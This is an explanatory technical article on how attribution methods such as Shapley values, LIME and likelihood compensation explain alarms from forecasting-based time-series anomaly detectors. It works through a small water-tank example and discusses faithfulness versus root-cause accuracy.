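# Post-hoc explanations of time-series anomaly detectors and their faithfulness to the forecasting model

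## How a forecasting model detects anomalies, and what an explanation of an alarm claims

Time-series anomaly detection means finding when a stream of measurements departs from its usual behaviour. Water plants, power stations, data centres and mobile networks produce such streams, often from dozens or hundreds of sensors and actuators at once. The values from each sensor or actuator form a channel. Recorded faults are rare and a new fault may not resemble any earlier one, so many detectors learn only from normal operation. A common approach is to train a model to forecast the next values of the series and raise an alarm when the observed values differ too much from the forecast.

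Such an alarm indicates only that something in the plant is wrong. Operators also need to know where to look, and researchers have borrowed or developed methods to identify which channels and time steps were responsible for a trained detector's alarm. The results are easy to misread because a list of channels may describe what the model computed, where the fault began, or only what an engineer would expect to see, and these can differ.

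### From a window of readings to an alarm

Write $x_{t,c}$ for the reading of channel $c$ at time step $t$, and $x_t$ for the readings of all $C$ channels together. The calculation starts from a window, the stretch of past values that the model receives as input. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used windows of 50 time steps (ICS are industrial control systems, the machinery that runs plants and grids). The forecaster is the trained model $f$ that turns a window of length $h$ into a prediction of the next readings:

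$$\hat{x}_t = f(x_{t-h}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

When the real readings arrive, the detector computes a channel error for each channel, usually the squared difference between the observed and the forecast value:

$$e_{t,c} = (x_{t,c} - \hat{x}_{t,c})^2$$

The anomaly score boils the channel errors down to a single number, here their mean:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} e_{t,c}$$

Detectors combine forecast errors into an anomaly score in different ways. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) sums unsquared errors, and the survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that averages over several forecast steps. Summing over channels instead of averaging only rescales the score. Squaring gives more weight to channels with large errors, so one channel that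 misses by 6 adds as much as four channels that miss by 3. Uray and colleagues also rescale every channel to zero mean and unit variance beforehand. Without some rescaling, a channel recorded in large units would dominate the score.

Finally the detector compares the score with a threshold $\tau$ and raises the alarm if $s_t > \tau$. The threshold comes from normal data. One runs the forecaster over a stretch of fault-free operation, collects the scores and takes a high percentile $q$ of them:

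$$\tau = Q_q\big(\{ s_t : t \in \text{normal operation} \}\big)$$

Fung and colleagues trained their neural networks on 80% of the normal recording and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the errors on the remaining 20%. At one reading a second, this gives about 43 seconds of false alarms a day, assuming that future normal data resemble the past. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, used the 95th percentile of the training scores, which flags one normal window in twenty. Neither procedure needs labelled faults. But a fixed threshold can become outdated. Zhong and colleagues point out that a change in how a plant operates can shift the scores even when nothing has failed. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed threshold with conformal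 prediction, a statistical technique for calibrating how unusual a new value is. The forecaster, the error, the score and the threshold together make up the detector.

A water tank small enough to work out by hand shows the whole chain. It has two channels, the level and the inflow, and the forecaster predicts only the level:

$$\text{next level} = 0.8 \times \text{current level} + 0.5 \times \text{inflow}$$

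With a level of 10 and an inflow of 4, the forecast is 8 + 2 = 10. The gauge then reads 16, so the channel error is (16 − 10)² = 36. The anomaly score is also 36 because the level is the only channel with a forecast. Suppose the forecast almost never misses by more than 3 in normal running, and the engineers have therefore set the threshold at 3² = 9. The alarm sounds because the score exceeds this threshold.

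### The forecasters in use

Reconstruction-based detectors, the design most similar to forecasting detectors, compress a window of data and rebuild it, so their error measures how badly the model reproduces values it has already received. The terminology overlaps, and Fung and colleagues also call a forecaster's error a "reconstruction error".

Almost any model that predicts numbers can serve as the forecaster. Detectors in 2025 and 2026 still use linear autoregression, ridge regression and boosted decision trees, alongside recurrent and convolutional networks and transformers such as PatchTST. The newest forecasters are pretrained "foundation models", which learn from large collections of unrelated series and then forecast a new one without further training. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) describes three current families: Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM.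 *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) lists Chronos, TimesFM and the older Lag-Llama as detectors whose score is the forecast error. *KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (2026) feeds the forecast errors of Chronos-2 into a detector for mobile networks.

A more accurate forecasting model does not necessarily detect anomalies better. On twelve building electricity meters, Wen and Chen found that TimesFM 2.5 forecast most accurately, but boosted trees scored slightly higher on one of two measures of how well the errors identified artificial anomalies (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.164 against 0.158). *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a case study of one industrial detector, likewise found that predicting normal behaviour better did not determine how well attacks stood out. In an extreme case, Uray and colleagues applied TimesFM without further training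 to data from a water-treatment plant. Its error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell to nearly zero in between. Once the input window lay wholly inside the anomaly, the model had adapted and forecast the faulty behaviour as accurately as normal behaviour. Channel errors from the middle of such a fault therefore do little to explain it.

The difference between forecasters that matters most for explanation is whether they mix channels. A channel-independent model forecasts each channel from its own past, while a channel-mixing model lets every channel influence the forecast of every other. Mixing often improves accuracy but makes the origin of an error much harder to trace.

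### Attributions and baselines

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, by a procedure that is not part of the detector's own calculation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, contrast it with models that people can simply read, such as a small decision tree. The tank forecaster is readable in this way because its two coefficients describe it completely. A network that takes in 50 time steps of 51 channels has 2,550 inputs and is too large to read.

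Most post-hoc explanations of alarms are attributions, which give each channel, time step or group of them a number for its contribution to an output. The output may be the forecast, the error or the alarm, and the numbers depend on which is chosen. Many methods measure contributions against a baseline, the reference values that replace an input when the method treats it as absent. In the tank, replacing the inflow of 4 with a baseline of 0 lowers the forecast from 10 to 8, so the inflow contributes 2. With a typical inflow of 3 as the baseline, the forecast drops only to 9.5, so the contribution is 0.5. Both figures are correct, so an attribution is hard to interpret if its baseline isn't stated. Some methods need no baseline. The plain gradient, for instance, is the rate at which the forecast changes per unit of inflow, which is 0.5 here.

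The detector also produces each channel's share of the total error, $e_{t,c} / \sum_k e_{t,k}$, as a by-product. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) classes forecasting and reconstruction methods as inherently explainable because they provide this breakdown. Strictly speaking, the breakdown is not post-hoc, because the detector already uses the channel errors to compute its score. It accounts for the score exactly but doesn't show which past readings led to the inaccurate forecast.

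### A faithful explanation can name a healthy channel

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model uses to produce its output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people, whatever the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model is right. Fault diagnosis adds root-cause accuracy, the degree to which an explanation names the channel where the fault or manipulation began.

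In the tank example, an explanation can be faithful to the forecaster without identifying the fault. Suppose the inflow meter has stuck at 4 while the real inflow has risen to 16. The true next level is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 16, which the level gauge correctly shows. The forecaster has applied its formula correctly to the readings it received, and the entire score of 36 comes from the level channel. A faithful breakdown of the score therefore points to the level, although the fault is in the inflow meter. An operator who has seen level gauges fail before may find that explanation plausible and replace a working gauge. Conversely, a rule of thumb that always points to the inflow meter would identify the true cause here without any connection to the forecaster.

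Large channel-mixing forecasters show the same effect. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the loss of road sensors in three Californian traffic networks and measured forecasts only for the sensors that kept working. Its channel-mixing model turns each sensor's window into a vector, pools the vectors into one shared summary and passes that summary back to every channel. A failed sensor still gets a vector, because the monitoring software fills the gap with the sensor's average from the training data, and the summary carries the resulting distortion to every working sensor. When half the sensors in each network failed, the squared error on the working half rose by roughly 88%, 73% and 17% (calculated from the reported accuracy margins). The channel-independent PatchTST is unaffected because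 its inputs for a working sensor don't change.

That experiment tested forecasts, not alarms, and losing half a network is a severe outage. But by the formula for the score, larger errors on healthy channels raise $s_t$, and an exact breakdown of $s_t$ lists those channels. This can happen even when the channels are unrelated. In *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization*, Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues (2025) put an anomaly into one of two series with zero correlation, and a reconstruction-based transformer reconstructed the other series incorrectly. Their derivation relates the size of this effect to a learned weight between the two series, which training does not necessarily reduce to zero. Forecasting models probably vary a good deal in how much a fault in one channel affects their forecasts for others. *TS-Fault* (2026) includes a test of this for upstream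 sensor faults.

The plant can spread a fault too. Fung and colleagues found that, in one attack on a water-treatment testbed, the manipulated sensor's own error was too small to trigger the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had reacted and the total error had grown.

Comparing an explanation with the known fault therefore measures root-cause accuracy, even when a paper calls it something else. Stanzione and colleagues define explainability as showing which parts of the input contribute to the detected anomaly. However, their labels mark only the channels of the component they deliberately broke, although a server failure in their storage system disturbs metrics throughout the system. If a detector's score rose because of all those metrics, an explanation that correctly listed them would be marked down. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a faithful method has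 to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, so they would exclude such labels from any test of faithfulness. They also exclude human ratings, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

### Who reads explanations, and the harm in a convincing false one

The main readers of these explanations are the people who answer alarms. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners who operate, secure or advise on industrial systems. They expected attributions to help them see how components relate and choose the next diagnostic test, and some complained that they already wasted time chasing false alarms. They valued root-cause accuracy. They rated a list of ten channels 4.29 out of 5 for usefulness when it omitted the manipulated channel in 5% of attacks, but 1.57 when it did so in 40%. The sample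 was small, and the researchers had told respondents the error rate, which operators on shift don't know.

Readers easily move from "this channel stood out" to "this channel is the cause". *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector used in electricity production, where experts review a daily ranked report and operational teams treat its features as direct stand-ins for physical root causes. Most of the system's false alarms came from conditions unlike its training data. Those alarms have no root cause to find, and the useful question is what the model reacted to, which only a faithful explanation can answer.

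An explanation that reliably finds the fault is enough for dispatching a repair crew, even if it has little to do with the model. It is not enough for anyone who has to decide whether to believe the alarm, or for the engineers who maintain the detector. Suppose the tank forecaster had learned to rely on outdoor temperature because temperature and level happened to rise together during training. An explanation that attributed the alarm to the inflow would satisfy the engineers, and the dependence on temperature would remain until the first cold week set off a run of false alarms. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. They argue that if the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They add that even experts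 tend to trust explanations too much.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured how often explanations mislead people, using images of manufactured products rather than time series. Its 32 participants judged whether an inspection system's verdict was right and whether its explanation had helped. An explanation counted as misleading if the participant found it helpful but reached the wrong conclusion, which happened in 3.1% of cases for the paper's own system and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two others. Because this measure counts wrong conclusions, it could also include faithful explanations of a mistaken model. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) looks for a related failure in drone intrusion alerts, in which operators abandon a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice from the system.

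According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners call for training in how to interpret AI outputs and avoid over-reliance, in guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Such training can teach an operator to treat a channel named in an explanation as something to check, but not to spot an unfaithful attribution by looking at it, because the same ranked list of channels can appear whether or not the forecaster used them.

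## Explaining the forecast, the error or the alarm

An attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. A forecasting detector has three outputs that can be explained this way: the forecast, the error and the alarm. General-purpose explanation methods are designed for predictions, so the forecast is the easiest to explain. In the water tank example, the forecaster predicts a level of 10 from a current level of 10 and an inflow of 4. With baselines of 5 for the level and 2 for the inflow, it would have predicted 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The level reading accounts for 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 of the rise from 5 to 10, and the inflow reading accounts for 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.

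These two numbers describe the forecaster exactly, but they are the same whether the gauge next reads 16, which sets off the alarm, or 10, which matches the forecast. An operator who asks why the alarm sounded would get the answer 4 and 1, the same answer as when there is no alarm.

### Why attributions of the forecast ignore the deviation

Idé and Abe (2023) proved in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that the same thing happens with any forecaster under three of the most popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the forecaster's behaviour near the window. Shapley values average the effect of adding a reading to every combination of the others. Integrated gradients add up the slope of the forecast along a path from the baseline to the window. The proof covers models that predict one number from several inputs, so it applies to each channel of a forecast separately.

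Write $w$ for the readings in the window, $f(w)$ for the forecast of one channel and $y$ for the value observed afterwards. In a companion paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), Idé and Abe call an attribution $A$ "deviation-agnostic" if the score of every input $i$ stays the same when the observed value moves by any amount $\Delta$:

$$A_i(w, y) = A_i(w, y + \Delta)$$

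An attribution of $f(w)$ alone does not depend on $y$, because $y$ does not appear in it. The theorems show that explaining the deviation $f(w) - y$ instead gives the same attributions. Integrated gradients uses the slope of the output with respect to each reading in the window, and subtracting $y$ does not change that slope. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two expected outputs, one with the reading present and one without it. Both contain the same $-y$, which cancels. For LIME, subtracting $y$ shifts the output at every sample point near the window by the same amount, which changes the intercept of the linear fit but not its slopes.

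LIME explains the forecast's local slope, while Shapley values and integrated gradients explain the increment from a reference forecast to the actual one. Idé and Abe illustrate this with the function $2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the point (½, 0), where the prediction is 0. They compare observed values of 1, 0 and −1, of which 0 is perfectly normal. In all three cases, LIME scores the inputs −2π and 0, Shapley values are 0 for both, and integrated gradients give −2 and 0 from one baseline and −2/3 and 8/3 from another.

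These methods can still be faithful to the forecasting model. The forecast does not depend on the observed value $y$, which arrives later, so an attribution that changed with $y$ would misdescribe the forecast. But it is a mistake to present a faithful explanation of the forecast as an explanation of the anomaly.

### Explaining the squared error or the alarm instead

The proof relies on the error being the difference between the observed value and the forecast, so it fails when that difference is squared. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, hold the observed value fixed and compute a Shapley value of the squared error for every reading in the window. They call the result a "retrospective error attribution". *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) also measures the relevance of past values by changes in the prediction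 error.

In the tank, with the gauge at 16, the baseline forecast of 5 gives a squared error of 121. Restoring only the level reading raises the forecast to 9 and cuts the error to 49, while restoring only the inflow reading gives a forecast of 6 and an error of 100. With both restored, the error is 36. Averaged over the two orders, the level contributes (−72 − 64)/2 = −68 and the inflow (−21 − 13)/2 = −17. (Zhao and colleagues explain the negative of the error, so their signs would be reversed.) Both contributions are negative because the real readings moved the forecast closer to 16. Together they account for the drop in error from 121 to 36, but not for the remaining 36, which set off the alarm.

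The ratio is still 4 to 1. This is no accident of the numbers. If $q_i$ is the contribution of reading $i$ to a linear forecast, $\hat{y}_0$ the baseline forecast and $\hat{y}$ the actual one, the expansion that Zhao and colleagues give for linear forecasters leads to

$$\phi_i = q_i\,(\hat{y}_0 + \hat{y} - 2y)$$

The observed value appears only in the bracket, which all readings share. It can enlarge every score, shrink them all or flip all their signs, but it cannot change which reading comes first. A gauge reading of 4, which also produces an error of 36, would give +28 and +7. So the theorem does not strictly cover the squared error, but for one output of a linear forecaster the ranking still does not depend on the anomaly. This applies to models in real use, such as DLinear, which adds linear forecasts of the trend and the remainder. For a nonlinear forecaster, the Shapley value of the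 squared error is $\phi_i(f^2) - 2y\,\phi_i(f)$. The two terms no longer share a factor, so the ranking can change with $y$.

Another option is to treat the observed value as an input too, with a baseline of 5, the same as the baseline forecast, so that the baseline error is zero. The observed value then receives +66, the level −24 and the inflow −6, which add up to the full 36. When the gauge reads 10 and matches the forecast, all three receive zero. This seems much closer to what an operator wants, because the attribution is zero when nothing is wrong.

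It can also give odd results. With the gauge at 4, the error is again 36, but now the level gets +24 and the inflow and the observed value get +6 each. Because 4 is close to the baseline of 5, the calculation treats the observation as ordinary and attributes most of the error to the rise in the forecast. Choosing a baseline for the observed value therefore means deciding in advance what counts as a normal reading. The attributions to the two window readings, level and inflow, stay in the ratio 4 to 1 throughout.

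The alarm is the coarsest output, 1 if the squared error exceeds the threshold of 9 and 0 otherwise. With the observed value fixed at 16, the alarm sounds for every combination of real and baseline readings, so both readings get zero. With the observed value as an input, the level reading and the observed value get ½ each. The level reading gets half because, with the observed value at its baseline of 5, the level reading alone would produce a forecast of 9 and a squared error of 16, enough for an alarm. Thresholding discards how far the error exceeded 9, and with it most of the useful information.

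The table lists the scores for the level, then the inflow, then the observed value where it counts as an input.

| Explained output | Gauge reads 10, no alarm | Gauge reads 16, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Forecast minus observed value | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Squared error, observed value fixed | −20, −5 | −68, −17 |
| Squared error, observed value as an input | 0, 0, 0 | −24, −6, +66 |
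| Alarm, observed value fixed | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alarm, observed value as an input | 0, 0, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |

Every row is a correct Shapley calculation on the same forecaster, the same window and the same baselines for the two readings.

### With several channels, the errors become weights

Most detectors forecast many channels and add up their errors, and this weakens the blindness considerably. Let $f_k(w)$ be the forecast of channel $k$ and $y_k$ its observed value. By the chain rule, the slope of the summed squared error $s$ with respect to reading $w_i$ is

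$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial w_i} = -2 \sum_k \big(y_k - f_k(w)\big)\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial w_i}$$

The first factor in each term is a channel's signed deviation, which weights the second factor, the ordinary sensitivity of that channel's forecast. The sensitivity does not depend on the observed values. A channel contributes nothing if its forecast was right and dominates if its forecast was far off. With a single channel, the weight multiplies every score equally, which is why it could not change the ranking. With several channels, the weights differ, so the ranking can depend on which channels were anomalous.

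Suppose the tank forecaster also predicted the next inflow by repeating the current one. If the level forecast is off by 6 and the inflow forecast is right, the slopes are −2 × 6 × 0.8 = −9.6 for the level reading and −2 × 6 × 0.5 = −6 for the inflow reading, so the level ranks first. If, with the same forecaster and window, the observed inflow is 9 where the forecast was 4, the slope for the inflow reading becomes −2 × (6 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) = −16, and the inflow ranks first.

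Because the weights are signed, the channels' contributions can also cancel. If one channel came in above its forecast and another below, a reading that raises both forecasts may score close to zero even though both depend on it heavily. A near-zero score in a gradient of the total error is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts don't depend on the reading.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe's own remedy is likelihood compensation, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. The method searches for the smallest correction to the inputs that would have made the observed value likely, and takes the size of each input's correction as that input's responsibility for the anomaly. The researchers describe this as the deviation "measured horizontally". On a graph of the forecast against one input, the correction is the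 horizontal distance from the observed point to the curve, while the usual error is the vertical distance.

Formally, the correction $\delta$ minimises

$$\frac{[\,y - f(w + \delta)\,]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term comes from assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, so that a small squared error means a high likelihood. The other two keep the correction small, and the last one also pushes minor corrections to exactly zero. The procedure needs only the ability to query the forecaster, not its internals or its training data:

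1. Estimate $\sigma^2$ from the squared errors on other recorded samples, with more weight on samples that resemble the one in question. If there are too few of them, set it from prior knowledge.
2. Start with a correction close to zero. Query the forecaster at slightly altered inputs to estimate how fast the forecast changes with each one.
3. Move each input in the direction that brings the forecast closer to the observed value, in proportion to the remaining deviation and to the slope.
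4. Shrink every correction towards zero by a fixed amount, and set to zero any that is smaller than that amount.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the correction settles.

If the penalties are weak, it settles either where the corrected forecast equals the observed value or where the slope is zero and no small change would help further.

In the tank example, the correction has to raise the forecast by 6. With weak penalties and the third term switched off, the smallest such correction adds about 5.4 to the level and 3.4 to the inflow. If the gauge had read 10, the correction would be zero, and if it had read 4, the correction would be the same size with the opposite sign. The deviation therefore changes the size and sign of the scores here, but the two corrections always keep the ratio of the coefficients, 8 to 5, so the order again stays the same.

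The sign alone is useful because it shows whether a reading was too high or too low. Idé and Abe examined an outlier in a standard set of Boston house prices. LIME gave the number of rooms a positive score, reflecting only that more rooms generally mean a higher price. Likelihood compensation gave it a negative score, meaning that the homes had rather too many rooms for such a low price. In Californian data, one district had an unusually high number of people per household, but the correction for this was nearly zero because household size has almost no effect on the predicted price. The largest correction was an increase in the district's median income, which was too low for the observed price.

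Idé and Abe compared the methods on the five most extreme outliers in each of three datasets. On average, LIME and likelihood compensation shared 80% to 100% of the top quarter of inputs ranked by absolute score, but the signs agreed for only 48% to 85% of inputs. Someone who only wants a shortlist may therefore lose little by using a method that ignores the deviation, such as LIME. But the datasets were static tables with 9 to 13 inputs and one output each, and agreement between two methods does not establish that either is right.

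The most practical test was on an office building in India. A commercial black-box tool predicted the building's hourly power consumption from twelve weather and calendar inputs. In a month of data, the anomaly score stood out on October 2 and October 18 to 20. Idé and colleagues computed one correction per day from its 24 hourly values. Around October 19, a Thursday, the largest corrections fell on the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, meaning that the building had used power as if it were a weekend. October 2 and 19 were both national holidays, and the researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the prediction tool lacked a full calendar. LIME applied to the same data showed little beyond a weekly pattern.

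This is a good example of an explanation that traces an alarm to an error in the model. But it is only one case, and the researchers judged the explanation by whether it made sense and whether the experts involved appreciated it. The researchers had set the penalties to produce the sparsity and scale that these experts preferred, so plausibility partly shaped the scores. Nobody tested whether the model relied on the weekend indicators as the corrections implied, for instance by changing the indicators and observing the forecast over many days.

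A more basic limitation for forecasting detectors is that likelihood compensation assigns the whole deviation to the inputs and takes the observed value as roughly correct. Idé and Abe allow for ordinary noise in $y$, but say that if it is wrong by far more than that, the problem becomes "ill-posed" for any attribution method. In a plant, the newest reading is often the faulty one. If the tank's gauge had broken and shown 16 at a true level of 10, the method would still raise the previous level by 5.4 and the inflow by 3.4. It would make the same corrections in the earlier case of the stuck inflow meter, where the right correction is 12 for the inflow and nothing for the level, so the smallest correction need not be the true one. Idé and Abe's later method, generative perturbation analysis, puts a probability distribution around each correction, which helps to show when an input could take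 many values without affecting the fit, but it still attributes the deviation to the inputs.

### Ranking channels by their own errors

The simplest way to explain an alarm is to rank the channels by error and inspect the largest first, which requires no added method. Fung and colleagues compare everything else against this ranking. It also fits the algebra above. The slope of the summed error with respect to the observed value of channel $k$ is $2(y_k - f_k(w))$, so the channels with the largest errors are also those whose observed values affect the score most. Unlike an attribution of the forecast, the ranking depends entirely on the deviation.

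*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) raised the main objection. A large error in one channel may stem from abnormal behaviour in another, so the channel with the largest error need not be the source of the anomaly. Takeishi's detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that compresses correlated measurements into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. The data were specifications of cars sold in 2004. In each trial, he replaced one feature of one car with the highest value of that feature in the test set. In one trial where he changed the weight, the largest error was in the engine size.

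This is unsurprising given the mathematics of PCA. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Bx$, where $B$ projects the data onto the dimensions kept. If feature $j$ of a perfectly reconstructed record changes by $\Delta$, the squared errors of all features sum to $(1 - B_{jj})\Delta^2$. Feature $j$ contributes only $(1 - B_{jj})^2\Delta^2$, a share of $1 - B_{jj}$. The diagonal entries of $B$ sum to the number of dimensions kept, which was 8 for Takeishi's 11 features. On average, the altered feature therefore accounts for 3/11 of the total error, or about 27%, and the other ten features account for the rest.

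This affects a forecaster less at first. PCA uses the altered value to rebuild every feature at once, whereas a forecast for time $t$ uses only readings up to $t - 1$. The first faulty reading can therefore change only its own channel's error, unless the plant has already reacted within that step. From the next step on, the faulty reading is part of the input window, and a channel-mixing forecaster can let it affect the forecast for every channel. Error rankings are thus best justified at the very start of a fault, but detectors often raise the alarm later, as in the water-treatment attack mentioned earlier.

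Takeishi proposed replacing the raw reconstruction errors with Shapley values of the total error, filling in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. The Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for the raw errors. The two methods usually differed less on ten standard anomaly-detection datasets, where the median correlation between them on the anomalous records ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. Like raw errors, Shapley values can also implicate a healthy channel. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) studied pairs of sensors whose readings depend on each other, with an anomaly only in the second. In some of these cases, a test based on Shapley values wrongly flagged the first sensor with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew. Averaging over combinations of channels divides the effects of dependence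 among them, so a healthy channel may be assigned part of the anomaly.

### Explaining only the channel with the largest error

Researchers often use error ranking to choose which channel's forecast to explain. The software for LIME and SHAP (a widely used implementation of Shapley values) is designed for models with one output, but a detector for a water plant may have 51 outputs. Fung and colleagues, following earlier work on industrial control systems, find the channel with the largest error and compute attributions for that channel alone. They do the same with LEMNA, a relative of LIME developed for security applications.

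The observed values are then used only to select the channel. After that, Idé and Abe's theorem applies in full, so two alarms with the same window and the same worst channel get the same explanation, whether that channel was far above or far below its forecast.

The shortcut also leaves out every other channel, however much it contributed to the score. In the two-channel tank with misses of 6 and 5, the level accounts for 36 of a total squared error of 61, so 41% of the score goes unexplained. The level forecast has a sensitivity of 0.8 to the level reading and 0.5 to the inflow reading, so the shortcut ranks the level first, whereas the gradient of the summed error ranks the inflow first. If the inflow had missed by 6.1 rather than 5, the shortcut would have explained the inflow forecast instead and given the level reading no weight. When a disturbance has spread and dozens of channels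 miss by similar amounts, noise may determine which channel's forecast is explained. With a channel-independent forecaster, the attribution can't include any other channel, so it adds only which time steps mattered to the error ranking.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies a more careful variant to autoencoders, neural networks that compress and rebuild their input. The method selects as many of the highest-error features as are needed to cover a chosen share of the total error, and computes SHAP values for the reconstruction of each one. It then labels the inputs according to the direction of the error. If the true value is above the reconstructed one, inputs that pushed the reconstruction down are "contributing" to the anomaly and inputs that pushed it up are "offsetting" it. If the true value is below, the labels swap.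 For the tank with the gauge at 16, both readings would be offsetting, in agreement with the −68 and −17 found earlier. This is a fair description of the alarm, because no reading in the window made the forecast worse compared with the baseline. With the gauge at 4, both would be contributing. Once the features are selected, the method ignores the size of the error, and it leaves the features below the cut-off unexplained.

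The choice of output also complicates comparisons between methods. Fung and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and LEMNA to the single worst channel, but computed their gradient-based saliency maps on the mean squared error over all channels. A difference in accuracy between SHAP and a saliency map could therefore come from how each method calculates its scores or from the different outputs they explain.

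## Shapley-value attributions over channels and time steps

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. To explain a detector, one treats its inputs as the players and the forecast, the error or the alarm as the winnings. A coalition $S$ is any set of players, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and replacement values stand in for the rest. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

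$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when player $i$ joins the coalition. In the fraction, $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$ that leave out $i$. The whole fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$ if all $n$ arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average of this change over all orders of arrival, and Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) write it directly in that form in *TsSHAP*.

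For the tank with its gauge at 16, the previous section gave the shares of the squared error as −24 for the level, −6 for the inflow and +66 for the observed value, with baselines of 5, 2 and 5. Three players form eight coalitions:

| Real values kept | Forecast | Observed value used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Level | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Inflow | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Level, inflow | 10 | 5 | 25 |
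| Observed value | 5 | 16 | 121 |
| Level, observed value | 9 | 16 | 49 |
| Inflow, observed value | 6 | 16 | 100 |
| All three | 10 | 16 | 36 |

The fraction is 1/3 when a player joins neither or both of the others, and 1/6 when it joins just one. So

$$\phi_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac13(121-0) + \tfrac16(49-16) + \tfrac16(100-1) + \tfrac13(36-25) = 66$$

$$\phi_{\text{level}} = \tfrac13(16-0) + \tfrac16(25-1) + \tfrac16(49-121) + \tfrac13(36-100) = -24$$

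The same calculation gives −6 for the inflow. The level reading raises the error by 16 on its own but lowers it by 72 once the observed value of 16 is in place. The −24 is an average of such opposite effects, so it does not describe any individual effect.

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, name three properties that make the method popular. The values add up to the total, here 36 (efficiency), players with equal contributions get equal values (symmetry), and a player that never changes the output gets zero (dummy). But these properties hold for any function $v$, even one built on absurd replacement values, so they don't guarantee a sensible explanation.

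Applying the formula to a window requires choosing which output to divide among the players, what counts as a player, and what replaces an absent player. The choice of player largely determines the amount of computation, because $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. If every cell (one reading of one channel at one time step) is a player, a window of 50 time steps and 51 channels has 2,550 players, and the number of coalitions has 768 digits.

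KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the SHAP software, therefore samples coalitions at random, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the outputs by weighted least squares. The function has one coefficient per player, which estimates that player's Shapley value. The software's recommended sample size is twice the number of players plus 2,048. For 2,550 cells, that is 7,148 coalitions, or fewer than three per coefficient. If the replacement values come from a set of background windows, the model must run once for each pair of coalition and background window.

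### Cells, time steps, channels and segments as players

TempShap, a method by Zhao and colleagues, divides the squared error of a forecast among the cells of the input window, keeping every cell as a separate player. It first sets every reading to its channel's training mean, then restores the cells one at a time in random order and records how much the error changes each time. For a window of 2,550 cells, one pass takes 2,551 model runs and yields one contribution per cell. TempShap then repeats the pass in reverse order and averages the two. At the default of 32 such pairs, a window of this size would need 163,264 runs.

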